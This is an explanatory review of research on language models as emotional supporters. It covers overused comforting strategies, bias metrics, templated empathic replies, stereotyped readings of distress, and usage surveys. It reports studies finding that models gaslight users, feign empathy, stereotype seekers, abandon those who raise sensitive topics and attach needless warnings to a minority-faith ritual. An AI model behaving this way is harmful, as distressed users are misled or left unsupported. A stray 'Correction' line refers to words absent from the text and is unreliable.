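# Stereotypes, Repeated Comforting Strategies and Uniform Replies in Emotional Support from Language Models

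## How language models give emotional support, and the two concerns

Emotional support is the attention, comfort and sometimes suggestions that a friend offers after bad news. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, can produce similar messages, and people now describe their troubles to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers call this kind of dialogue an emotional support conversation. The seeker describes distress, and the supporter tries to reduce it as a friend or peer would, without giving professional treatment. Studies of models as supporters have raised two concerns. Models rely on a small set of comforting strategies, and they sometimes interpret a person's distress according to stereotypes about gender, culture or another identity.

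In an invented example, a person seeking support writes, "I'm Nigerian, I'm 29, and I've just failed my accounting exam for the second time. I haven't told anyone and I can't sleep." One model might answer with stock comfort: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. It sounds like you're under a lot of pressure, and it makes sense that you feel overwhelmed. Try to be kind to yourself, and remember that one exam doesn't define you." Another might answer with a stereotype: "Nigerian families often expect a great deal of their children, so you must be dreading your parents' disappointment. Try telling them that your worth doesn't depend on your grades."

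Each sentence of the stock comforting reply is harmless, but the reply would suit almost anyone if "exam" were replaced with "breakup" or "job". Someone who reads it once can't notice this, but a researcher comparing replies to hundreds of people can, and so can a person who keeps talking to the same model for a while.

The reply about Nigerian families fails differently, by making a guess about parents the seeker never mentioned. The guess could be right, but its only basis is the seeker's nationality, which the reply treats as the cause of the distress (a pattern called distress attribution). A researcher can test whether the word "Nigerian" produced the guess by running a counterfactual audit, which means replacing the word with "Norwegian", leaving the rest of the message unchanged and comparing the replies.

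Fixing one fault can make the other worse. A model that ignores who the seeker is tends to sound generic, but telling it to consider the seeker's background can introduce stereotypes.

### How a model comes to write such replies

Training usually has three stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. That text includes advice forums, self-help pages and novels. From it the model learns how people usually express sympathy, and what writers often associate with Nigerians, mothers or men who cry.

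Next, developers fine-tune the model, adjusting it to imitate conversations in which somebody replied well. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a small version of BlenderBot, a chat model from 2020, on support conversations. The original BlenderBot had answered a seeker worried about a friend's drinking by describing its own attempts to meet people in a new city. Human testers preferred the fine-tuned version in 73 of 100 comparisons and the original in 20. The fine-tuned version also used the different kinds of support in nearly the same proportions as the human supporters in its training data, so fine-tuning can pass on the habits of its examples as well as their skill.

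Developers then train the model on human preferences. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. If raters mostly like warmth and validation, those qualities will spread to replies on every subject. People rate model replies as more empathic than human ones. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found this again in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, where raters scored three models above human writers.

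*Correction: the words "with six-figure-free simplicity" in the last sentence are a slip of mine and should be deleted.*

It is harder to establish whether preference training narrows a model's range of support strategies. In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured which kinds of support various models favour. They caution that such leanings are hard to trace to particular training data, methods or model designs, even when a model's parameters are public.

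### ESConv: stages, strategies and tactics

A researcher who says that a model overuses some kind of support needs a list of the kinds of support and a record of how people give it. Much of this research takes both from ESConv, the dataset that Liu and colleagues built for their fine-tuning experiment. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field, counted 330 citations of ESConv by June 2025.

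The design adapts a theory of helping skills by the psychologist Clara Hill, who divides helping into exploration, insight and action. Insight involves reinterpreting a person's behaviour and feelings. Liu and colleagues judged this too difficult and risky for untrained supporters, so they replaced it with comforting. In their version, a supporter explores the problem, comforts the seeker through empathy and understanding, and then helps them act on the problem. The order is a guideline that supporters could depart from.

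Within these stages a supporter uses support strategies, of which ESConv has eight:

| Strategy | What the supporter does | Share of supporter messages |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem | 20.9% |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | Rephrases the seeker's account more concisely | 5.9% |
| Reflection of Feelings | Describes what the seeker feels | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | 9.4% |
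| Affirmation and Reassurance | Affirms strengths and encourages | 16.1% |
| Providing Suggestions | Proposes a change, without dictating it | 15.6% |
| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources | 6.1% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries or gives support of another kind | 18.1% |

Paid crowdworkers wrote the conversations. Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training. During a chat, the supporter chose a strategy and then wrote a message to fit it. Supporters often asked questions early on and made suggestions later, and they used affirmation at a fairly steady rate throughout. Seekers rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after it. That drop overstates the effect of an ordinary peer conversation, because Liu and colleagues used improvement as one of the criteria for choosing the 1,053 conversations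 they kept.

ESConv is therefore a record of fairly successful peer support, but it is a poor guide to professional practice. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) notes that peers often disclose their own experiences and make small talk, both of which professional counselling norms discourage.

A strategy label describes what a whole message mainly does, while an empathic tactic is a smaller unit within a message. Gueorguieva and colleagues had annotators mark the exact phrase that expressed each of ten tactics: emotional expression, empowerment, validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal, self-disclosure, advice, assistance and questioning. Several of these names overlap with ESConv's strategies, so readers need to check whether a label applies to a phrase or a whole message.

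The stock comfort about the accounting exam would probably count as a single strategy, Affirmation and Reassurance, but it contains five tactics. "I'm so sorry" is emotional expression, "it sounds like you're under a lot of pressure" is paraphrasing, "it makes sense that you feel overwhelmed" is validation, "try to be kind to yourself" is advice, and the closing remark about the exam is reappraisal, an attempt to change a belief. One strategy label is adequate for a message from an ESConv supporter, since these messages averaged about 20 words and supporters could send several in a row. It leaves out much more of a model's reply, because replies from the six models that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested averaged between 120 and 234 words.

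### How many people use chatbots for support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary widely. In the broadest comparison, *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries in November 2025. Overall, 28.9% had used a chatbot for emotional support, ranging from 20.2% in France to 59.0% in the United Kingdom, with 31.5% in the United States. Users most often wanted help with stress and anxiety (49.4%), while 17.6% wanted company to ease loneliness. They valued constant availability most, followed by low cost and being able to express feelings without human judgement.

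Those country rates may be unreliable. The respondents came from an online panel with quotas, and every country supplied between 184 and 200 users, while the number of non-users ranged from 128 to 750. This suggests that the quota applied to users, which would make the rates poor estimates for whole populations. The survey also defined support broadly enough to include personal reflection. When 731 users shared their most recent support message, only 267 of the messages concerned mental wellbeing or relationships. Another 158 were about productivity or knowledge, and 213 were filler, refusals or similar.

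In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found a much lower American figure, with one in ten of 5,119 adults using chatbots for emotional support. Younger people may do so more. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a representative survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, and The Washington Times (2026) gives the exact result as 19.2%, up from 13.1% a year earlier. But Dolan's *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary students in England said they used chatbots for mental health support.

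The estimates vary partly because they are shares of different groups. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, counts only adults who already use generative AI, and reports that nearly a third of them use it for mental health support. Among those users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

The concern about sameness depends on which chatbots people use as well as how many people use them. In the seven-country survey, 79.7% of users named ChatGPT, so a verbal habit in one company's model can reach a large share of the people who seek support this way.

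### Model counsellors against professional codes

ESConv describes what peers do. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied the stricter standard of professional codes of conduct, such as the American Psychological Association's. Their study ran from May 2023 to October 2024 and covered models from GPT-3 and GPT-4 to Llama 3.2 and Claude 3, all much older than the leading systems of late 2026.

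Seven trained peer counsellors wrote prompts instructing the models to practise cognitive behavioural therapy, which works by examining and revising unhelpful thoughts. They tried the prompts on themselves in 110 sessions and discussed the results in weekly groups, which a researcher observed. Separately, three licensed psychologists reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers created these by giving a model public transcripts of human counselling up to a client's message and having it write the next reply. This avoided any risk to real clients, but the client's later lines answered a human counsellor, so the simulation could not show how a client would have reacted to the model.

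From both sets of comments the researchers drew 15 violations under five themes:

| Theme | Violations |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Rigid adherence to a method; dismissal of lived experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Overlong, one-sided replies; imposed solutions; validation of unhealthy beliefs; gaslighting, such as wrongly blaming users for their own distress |
| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I understand" that imply a self; posing as a companion |
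| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Greater risk for users who cannot spot errors; poor handling of crises; failure to recognise limits and refer users elsewhere; abandonment of users who raise sensitive topics |

In both violations under contextual adaptation, the model fails to adapt its response to the person. In several sessions, a model classified completely different thoughts as the same error, "black-and-white thinking". One psychologist complained of "generic and rote definitions pulled from self-help books". In another session, a client from the Global South described breaking family rules and hurting her mother, and the model replied with general remarks about self-worth.

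The evidence for the three violations under discrimination comes from particular incidents. A peer counsellor saw a model treat a user's conflict with family values as a matter of independence and personal boundaries, although the user was worried about their role in the family. Another found that messages about female perpetrators triggered warnings while a message about a male perpetrator did not. A message about a ritual from a minority faith also triggered an automatic warning. Iftikhar and colleagues acknowledge that the gender difference could come from the platform's moderation rather than the model. They suggest that the cultural failures may come from pretraining, since text from the public internet mostly represents Western values.

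Self-disclosure is one of ESConv's eight strategies, and human peers used it in nearly a tenth of their messages. The practitioners in this study, however, regarded any self-disclosure by a model as deceptive, because a model has no experience to disclose. This disagreement affects every later judgement of what good support is, because a model that copied human peers faithfully would score well by ESConv's standard but violate the practitioners' standard.

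The study is good evidence that these failures occur and that careful prompting did not remove them from the models of the time. It does not report how often models or human counsellors fail in these ways, and its sessions came from a single platform specialising in one kind of therapy. It also did not vary a client's stated identity while keeping the message the same, so it cannot distinguish replies that are insensitive to one group from replies that are equally generic for everybody. Nor does it show whether models exaggerate differences between groups beyond those in human data, a problem known as stereotype amplification.

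## Why models choose the same few support strategies

Kang and colleagues had GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT choose one of ESConv's eight support strategies for a supporter's next message. GPT-4 chose Affirmation and Reassurance 60% of the time and ChatGPT chose it 64% of the time, while human supporters had used it in 17.9% of the same 4,833 cases. The human supporters had asked a question in 16.6% of cases, and each model chose to do so in 1.4%. If someone mentioned a failed exam, either model would probably affirm their strengths before asking what had happened.

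Other models favour different strategies. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, affirmed in 32% of cases and asked questions slightly more often than people did (19.6%). Some models tested in 2025 and 2026 ask far more questions than human supporters. Any explanation therefore has to cover both why models favour certain strategies and why those strategies vary with the model and the test.

### From human labels to a bias score

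The test splits the supporter's work into two steps. The model reads the conversation so far, $C$, and the seeker's answers to a survey about their emotion and situation, $I$. It picks a strategy $S$, then writes a reply $R$ to fit it:

$$S \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid I, C), \qquad R \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid I, C, S)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the set of probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs. The model chooses a strategy before it writes its reply, so researchers can compare that choice with the strategy the human supporter used at the same point, which they treat as the correct answer.

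Proficiency, written $Q$, measures how closely the model's choice of strategies matches the human's. Each strategy gets an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. For Question, precision is the share of the model's questions that came where the human also asked one, and recall is the share of the human's questions that the model matched. $Q$ is the unweighted average of the eight F1 scores (the "macro F1"), multiplied by 100, so a rare strategy counts as much as a common one. On the main test set, a model that always affirmed would score just under 4, random choice scored 12.21, and ChatGPT scored 13.50.

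$Q$ shows how often a model misses, but it doesn't show which strategies the model puts in place of the right ones. For that, Kang and colleagues borrowed the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players from the results of matches. If the model affirms where the human asked a question, Affirmation has beaten Question. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times the model picked strategy $i$ when the human had used $j$. Each strategy has a preference $p_i$, and strategy $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. All the preferences start at 1, and a computer then updates them repeatedly:

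$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_i}{L_i}, \qquad W_i = \sum_j \frac{p_j}{p_i+p_j}\,w_{ij}, \qquad L_i = \sum_j \frac{1}{p_i+p_j}\,w_{ji}$$

$W_i$ adds up a strategy's wins, with more weight on wins over strong rivals. $L_i$ adds up its losses, with more weight on losses to weak rivals. After 20 rounds, the preferences are rescaled to sum to 8, so the average is 1 and a higher value means the model favours that strategy. For example, with only two strategies, if a model affirms 30 times where the human asked a question and asks 10 times where the human affirmed, its preference for Affirmation is three times its preference for Question.

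Preference bias, $B$, is the standard deviation of the eight preferences:

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}(p_i-\bar{p})^2}{8}}$$

An invented model with preferences of 3.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the eight strategies has a $B$ of about 1.02. The squared distances from the average of 1 add up to 8.38, dividing by 8 gives about 1.05, and $B$ is the square root of that. The favourite strategy accounts for three-quarters of the 8.38. $B$ would be zero if all eight preferences were equal and about 2.65 if one strategy held all 8 points. ChatGPT scored 1.38, mostly because its preference for Affirmation was 4.49.

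$B$ measures how lopsided a model's errors are, which is narrower than monotony. Correct choices drop out of the calculation because a strategy's wins and losses against itself cancel. If a model chooses Question when Affirmation is correct as often as it does the reverse, those errors balance.

A model that copied its human supporters exactly would get a $B$ of zero even if they affirmed in nine messages out of ten. A program that drew strategies at random in the human proportions, without using the conversation, would also score zero on average. A program that chose all eight strategies equally often would look biased, with a $B$ of about 0.91 on the main test set, because only 2.6% of human messages there carry the label Others and it would pick Others far too often. A low $B$ therefore doesn't guarantee variety, and the same model can get very different scores on test sets with different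 mixes of strategies.

The study also tested eight models separately on each of ESConv's three stages, and most did worst in the first, exploration. Psychologists who read the replies remarked on ChatGPT's excessive affirmation. Models tended to have higher F1 scores on the strategies they preferred, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.94. This is partly a result of how F1 is calculated, since a model that constantly picks a strategy will rarely miss a case that calls for it.

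### Repairs from inside and outside the model

Kang and colleagues tested six ways to correct this bias towards a few strategies, using two models. In three of them, the model worked without outside help. It either rewrote its reply, criticised the reply and then rewrote it (Self-Refine), or described the seeker's state before choosing a strategy. The other three methods gave the model outside help.

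| Method | ChatGPT Q | ChatGPT B | Llama 2 70B Q | Llama 2 70B B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 13.50 | 1.38 | 14.55 | 0.47 |
| Rewriting | 13.40 | 1.60 | 13.17 | 0.59 |
| Self-Refine | 12.37 | 1.53 | 13.15 | 0.55 |
| Describing the seeker's state first | 9.55 | 1.56 | 12.73 | 0.53 |
| Inferences from COMET, a model of everyday knowledge | 12.78 | 0.95 | 14.53 | 0.51 |
| Four example conversations | 16.91 | 0.82 | 15.14 | 0.44 |
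| Trained strategy planner | 21.09 | 0.36 | 21.09 | 0.36 |

Both models became more biased when they worked without outside help. As ChatGPT repeatedly rewrote its replies, it favoured the same strategies more strongly with each round and neglected the others further. The study compares this to the contact hypothesis in social psychology, which holds that prejudice between groups falls when their members meet. The comparison helps classify the methods, but it doesn't explain what happens in the model.

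The strategy planner, a second, smaller model, did best. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to predict the next strategy, using a training set with equal numbers of examples of each strategy. The large model is then told to write a reply using the predicted strategy. Both large models have the same scores in the last row because the planner chooses the strategy for both. Their own preferences may be as strong as before, and in at least one case ChatGPT was told to give information and wrote something else.

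Adding examples to the prompt is a simpler remedy because it requires no retraining, and it changed ChatGPT's choices considerably. With more than about eight examples, however, $B$ rose again because ChatGPT began to overuse the Others strategy.

### Whether a lower score means a better reply

Crowdworkers compared repaired and unrepaired ChatGPT replies to 100 conversations, using criteria that psychologists helped write. The criteria cover whether the seeker would accept the reply, whether it would help, and whether it takes account of the seeker's state. On overall satisfaction, replies produced with the planner beat unrepaired ones in 61.1% of comparisons and lost in 25.0%. Replies produced with four examples won 57.2% and lost 18.2%.

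Raters also preferred Self-Refine's replies to plain ChatGPT's, by 50.5% to 24.5%, although Self-Refine had raised $B$ and lowered $Q$. Something other than the balance of strategies must have pleased them. The study points out that COMET's replies, with a similar $Q$ and a much lower $B$, did slightly better against plain ChatGPT, at 52.1% to 20.5%. But raters never compared the two methods directly, so a gap that small is weak support for the importance of $B$.

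The evidence on bad replies is stronger. Raters gave 16.7% of plain ChatGPT's replies a satisfaction score below 3 out of 5, compared with 21.2% after rewriting, 17.4% after Self-Refine and 8.0% with the planner. The share fell to 3.8% when ChatGPT was given the human supporter's strategy. Average quality varied much less in a separate test, where ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.94 with no strategy, 3.92 with a random one and 4.06 with the human's. A well-chosen strategy seems to help mainly by preventing occasional very poor replies, as judged by raters who imagined the seeker's reaction.

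### Is the cause a gap in the model's knowledge?

Kang and colleagues could not trace the bias to a particular source. In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that it comes from the limits of what a model learned in pretraining about which strategy suits which situation. When the model lacks that knowledge, it falls back on a familiar strategy.

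To find those limits they prompted a model ten times with the same conversation, using a different example each time. The share of attempts that matched the human's strategy is $c$. A case is highly known if $c=1$, unknown if $c=0$ and weakly known if $c$ lies in between. They also measured how widely the ten choices spread over the set of strategies, using entropy:

$$e = -\sum_{s} p(s)\log p(s)$$

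where $p(s)$ is the share of attempts that chose strategy $s$. Entropy is zero when all ten choices agree and highest when they spread evenly. For ESConv's eight strategies, the reward then depends on the kind of case:

$$r_{\text{known}} = 1-\frac{e}{\log 8}, \qquad r_{\text{unknown}} = \frac{e}{\log 8}$$

Highly and weakly known cases both use the first formula, which rewards the model for settling on an answer. Unknown cases use the second, which rewards it for trying other strategies. The full reward is

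$$r = c + r_{\text{region}} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid h)}{P_\theta(y\mid h)}$$

where $r_{\text{region}}$ is whichever of the two applies. The last term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, that stops the model in training, $\pi$, from drifting too far from its starting point $P_\theta$ when it writes reply $y$ to conversation $h$.

Suppose the human asked a question, and the model chose Question three times and Affirmation seven times. Then $c$ is 0.3, the entropy term is about 0.71, and the reward before the penalty is about 1.01. If the model chose Question all ten times, the reward would be 2. Ten affirmations would get no reward, but five affirmations and five suggestions would get 0.33 for variety, even though all ten are wrong.

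The model learns from these rewards through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. It writes a group of replies to the same prompt, each reply receives a reward, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO uses the group's average as the benchmark, so it doesn't need a second model to estimate how good a typical reply is. It does need rewards that differ between replies within a set, but $c$ and $e$ each describe a whole set of attempts, and the published formulas don't show how the credit is divided.

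Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open models from 2024, after fine-tuning both on ESConv. Fine-tuning alone gave Qwen a $Q$ of 22.10 and a $B$ of 1.79. Ordinary GRPO, with rewards for correct strategies and format, raised $Q$ to 26.26 and lowered $B$ to 1.73. The new rewards left $Q$ almost unchanged at 26.16 and cut $B$ to 1.12. For Llama, $B$ was 1.30 after fine-tuning, 1.27 with ordinary GRPO and 1.03 with the new rewards. Raters also compared the new method with ordinary GRPO on 50 conversations. On satisfaction, they preferred the new method's replies in 41.3% of comparisons and ordinary GRPO's in 24.7%, and rated the rest as ties.

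The new rewards barely reduced bias on a second dataset, ExTES, which ChatGPT generated and which has sixteen strategies. There, $B$ fell from 0.65 to 0.64 for Qwen and from 0.75 to 0.73 for Llama. The ESConv results are also less certain because the training and test data may overlap. The models were trained on ESConv's standard training set, but the test cases, which came from the 2024 study, draw on all 1,300 conversations in the version of ESConv that both studies used. Unless somebody removed the overlap, the models may have seen some test conversations during training.

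The paper describes its finding as the fundamental cause of preference bias. Its best evidence is an experiment in which the models were trained only on weakly known cases. Qwen's $B$ fell from 1.79 to 1.22 and Llama's from 1.30 to 1.11, although $Q$ fell too. This shows that the choice of training cases affects the bias, but the selected set was also smaller than the full one, and the study reports no comparison with a random selection of the same size. A cruder selection, based on the models' statements of uncertainty, gave a $B$ of 1.35 for Qwen and 1.27 for Llama.

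There are two further reasons to doubt the causal claim. First, a case counts as unknown when all ten of the model's attempts differ from one person's choice, but the model may have made a reasonable choice each time. Second, in the study's baselines, adding two examples to the prompt reduced untrained Qwen's $B$ from 2.22 to 1.19 and untrained Llama's from 2.34 to 0.81. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's stored knowledge, so a large part of the bias must depend on how the model interprets the task. Uncertainty is a useful guide to which cases to train on, but the experiments show only that it correlates with the bias. Nobody has changed what a model learned in pretraining to test whether the bias changes as a result.

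The earlier warning about models working alone may not apply to every model. Self-Refine increased ChatGPT's bias, but in the baseline results it cut Qwen's from 2.22 to 1.16 and Llama's from 2.34 to 1.36.

### Training the choice and the wording separately

Another possible cause is the training method. Many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. If the worse reply asks a question, as the human supporter did, but asks it coldly, DPO makes the whole reply less likely, including its sensible choice of strategy.

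Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DecoupledESC*, avoid this by separately training a planner to choose the strategy and a writer to produce the reply. They collected faulty outputs from models they had fine-tuned on ESConv, and an LLM sorted the faults using examples from three psychologists. The planner trained on 21,370 pairs built from wrong strategies. The writer trained on 11,887 pairs in which the rejected reply lacked empathy, moved on from the seeker's emotion too early or used stock phrases.

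They used the same two small models as Zhou and colleagues and the same formula for $B$, yet the scores are far apart:

| Training | Qwen, test set with few Others | Llama, test set with few Others | Qwen, ordinary ESConv split | Llama, ordinary ESConv split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 2.34 | 2.17 | 1.03 |
| Fine-tuning on ESConv | 1.79 | 1.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| The study's full method | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

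The two columns on the right come from Zhang and colleagues. The gap between these columns and the others already appears after plain fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that their method is several times better. The mix of strategies in the test data probably explains much of the gap. The Others category makes up about 18% of ESConv as a whole but 2.6% of the test set that Zhou and colleagues used. A program that ignored the seeker and drew strategies in ESConv's overall proportions would score about zero on an ordinary split, but about 1.28 on the test set with few Others, close to the fine-tuned Llama's 1.30.

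Within the ordinary split, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, and separating the two jobs added a little more. Three licensed psychology experts preferred the separately trained Llama system to a jointly trained one for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. However, an LLM judge rated the final system lower on professionalism than Llama before fine-tuning (2.73 versus 3.21 out of 5), even though $B$ fell from 1.03 to 0.15. The LLM that classified the errors judged only 27% of the system's replies free of them.

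### Several strategies in one reply

All these studies ask a model for one strategy at a time. ESConv's supporters could send several messages in a row, and Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, counted how often they combined strategies. Of 13,767 turns, 2,525 used more than one strategy, and one used seven. Earlier tests had cut conversations between any two messages, so a model sometimes had to continue a supporter's unfinished turn without being told. It also had to choose a single label, even if it would have reassured the seeker and then asked a question.

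Bai and colleagues changed the test so that the last message always came from the seeker, and they told models that a reply could use one or more strategies. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, and no single strategy dominated the replies. Most models often used affirmation, reflection of feelings, questions and suggestions. DeepSeek-R1 asked questions and made suggestions more often than the human supporters did, although earlier studies had found both questions and suggestions to be rare.

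This is good evidence that the old format exaggerated how narrow the models were, but it doesn't prove that the format was wholly responsible. Most of the models were newer, and the prompt left out the strategy definitions, which the researchers had found could worsen performance. Frequencies also rise when a reply can carry several labels, and Bai and colleagues did not calculate $B$. Reassurance could still appear in nearly every reply, followed by a question.

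Their human evaluation raises a larger problem for the approach. Six raters with a background in psychology scored replies to 25 conversations on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.60 overall, GPT-4o 5.28 and the human supporters 4.42. Yet DeepSeek-R1 matched the humans' exact sequence of strategies in only 4.05% of turns. The system with the best match, a specially trained version of BlenderBot, reached 19.11% but got the lowest rating, 3.80. The raters said they favoured long, comprehensive replies, which helps the large models, but the ratings still suggest that several different sequences can suit the same moment.

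A follow-up paper, *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026), found an even wider gap. GPT-5 matched the human sequence of strategies in 0.67% of turns. A version of Llama 3.1 8B reached 33.5% after fine-tuning, training in explicit reasoning, and GRPO with a reward for sequences close to the human one. The trained model still combined strategies in only 7.7% of its replies, compared with 18.9% for people.

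Zhu and colleagues also tested whether combining strategies helps. GPT-5 played the seeker in 130 conversations and judged whether the seeker's distress had eased enough within ten turns. A Llama model limited to one strategy per turn succeeded in 13.85% of them. Allowing several strategies per turn, with no other change, raised this to 16.15% or 17.69%, depending on the method, or three or five more conversations. The best system reached 40%, but it also had the reasoning and GRPO training. Three annotators ranked the systems with several strategies above the single-strategy one, though the extra training may explain this.

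GPT-5 never succeeded as a supporter in this test. But in *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares replies from 16 models and from people to 300 support conversations, it came first and won 85.9% of its comparisons. The best human writer won 53.0%, and the original ESConv replies came last with 11.2%. The labels that count as correct in $Q$ and $B$ come from those ESConv replies, so a model can depart from the labels and write something people like better. The labels still have some value, because a clumsy reply can use the right strategy.

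### A different favourite in 2026

The newest measurements come from therapy transcripts rather than peer support. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They defined ten therapeutic "moves", such as inquiry, interpretation and "shared understanding", which covers reflecting, validating and paraphrasing. Each model read a real session up to some point and wrote the therapist's next turn, and an LLM judge labelled the moves. The judge agreed with five licensed psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another.

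The models made an inquiry in 64.4% of turns on average, compared with 27.4% for the human therapists. They showed shared understanding in 18.2% of turns, compared with 56.6% for the therapists. The GPT models of 2023 had reassured people and hardly asked them anything, but these models kept asking questions after the client had given enough detail to move on.

The instructions probably account for some of this. The prompt limited each turn to two sentences and one action, instructed the model to explore topics in depth, and described a question alone as a valid turn. Shared understanding often accompanies another action, so a limit of one would tend to exclude it. The therapists were also speaking aloud to people they could see. The results show that much newer models still strongly prefer one kind of reply, and that the preferred kind can change. Given these conditions, they can't show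 that models in general have moved from too much reassurance to too many questions.

The human part of the transcript also influences the models. When the models led whole sessions with a simulated client, inquiry dropped to 46.0% and shared understanding rose to 44.8%. Teaching or practising a coping skill fell from 7.6% of turns to 0.3%, because the models would continue an exercise a therapist had begun but almost never started one. Any test that gives a model a human conversation, including the ESConv tests, may hide such gaps.

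Baldo and colleagues then made each move a tool, a function that the model has to call before it writes. This restores the two steps of the 2024 test but lets the model do its own planning. In the human sessions, inquiry fell from 64.4% to 44.1%, and shared understanding doubled to 36.4%. The models also became more likely to match, in at least one of four attempts, a move that most of the psychologists had identified in the therapist's turn (63%, up from 55%). Listing the same moves in the prompt had little effect. Even with the tools, the models that led their own sessions taught a skill in no more than about 2% of their turns.

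## The shared template of a comforting reply

A model can vary its support strategies from message to message and still structure every reply the same way, which strategy labels can't capture. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) tried out twenty models as peer supporters and mentioned in a footnote that all the replies followed a similar template, which made the models hard to tell apart.

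Two years later, Gueorguieva and colleagues, including four members of the earlier team, tried to describe that template. They looked for a sequence of empathic tactics that many replies shared.

### Six models and two groups of people

Study 1 used 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family, work, travel and mental health. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 each answered every post, which gave 303 model replies. For comparison, 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies.

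Study 2 used 1,000 other posts and a newer model from each family: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The models produced 2,962 replies instead of 3,000 because a content filter blocked GPT-4o on 38 posts. This time the human reply to each post was its top-voted Reddit comment of at least 100 words. The six models in the two studies date from 2023 to 2025.

The researchers drew their list of ten tactics from earlier research on empathy and from the replies themselves. The seven that appear in the template have letters here.

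| Letter | Tactic | What the phrase does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Emotional expression | Gives the supporter's own reaction | "I'm so sorry" |
| V | Validation | Affirms or normalises the seeker's feelings | "Anyone would be upset" |
| P | Paraphrasing | Restates the seeker's situation or feelings | "You've failed the exam twice" |
| E | Empowerment | Praises the seeker's strength or ability | "You're stronger than you think" |
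| A | Advice | Suggests something to do | "Ask your tutor for feedback" |
| I | Information | Gives facts or resources | "The next sitting is in June" |
| R | Reappraisal | Offers another way to see the situation | "One exam doesn't define you" |
| – | Self-disclosure | Shares the supporter's own experience | "I failed it too" |
| – | Questioning | Asks about the situation or feelings | "Who have you told?" |
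| – | Assistance | Offers the supporter's own help | "I can test you on Sunday" |

In Study 1, three people labelled the same 100 replies and agreed fairly well on which tactics each sentence contained (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less about the sequence of tactics in each reply. The sequences were about 10.6 tactics long, and turning one person's sequence into another's took 3.68 changes on average. One of the three then labelled the remaining replies alone.

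Study 2 was too big for humans to label, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled it. On the Study 1 replies, the model's labels had an average F1 score of 0.70 against the human labels. The score was 0.84 for advice, but only 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal.

### Which tactics the models used

Almost every model reply paraphrased the seeker's post and validated their feelings. The table gives the percentage of each model's replies that used a given tactic at least once.

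| Tactic | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 100 | 100 | 97.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 95.2 |
| Validation | 90.1 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 96.0 | 89.1 | 94.6 |
| Advice | 96.0 | 89.1 | 99.0 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 81.0 |

Advice and information were both less common in Study 2. Information fell from 94.1% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies to 58.1% of GPT-4o's. The choice of forums may explain part of the drop, since Study 2 included r/offmychest and r/confessions, where people often want someone to listen more than they want advice.

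None of the three models in Study 1 disclosed an experience of its own, while 17.2% of the human replies did. The models also rarely asked a question or offered personal help. Llama 3.1 did each in 10.9% of its replies, and Qwen2.5 did each in about 1%.

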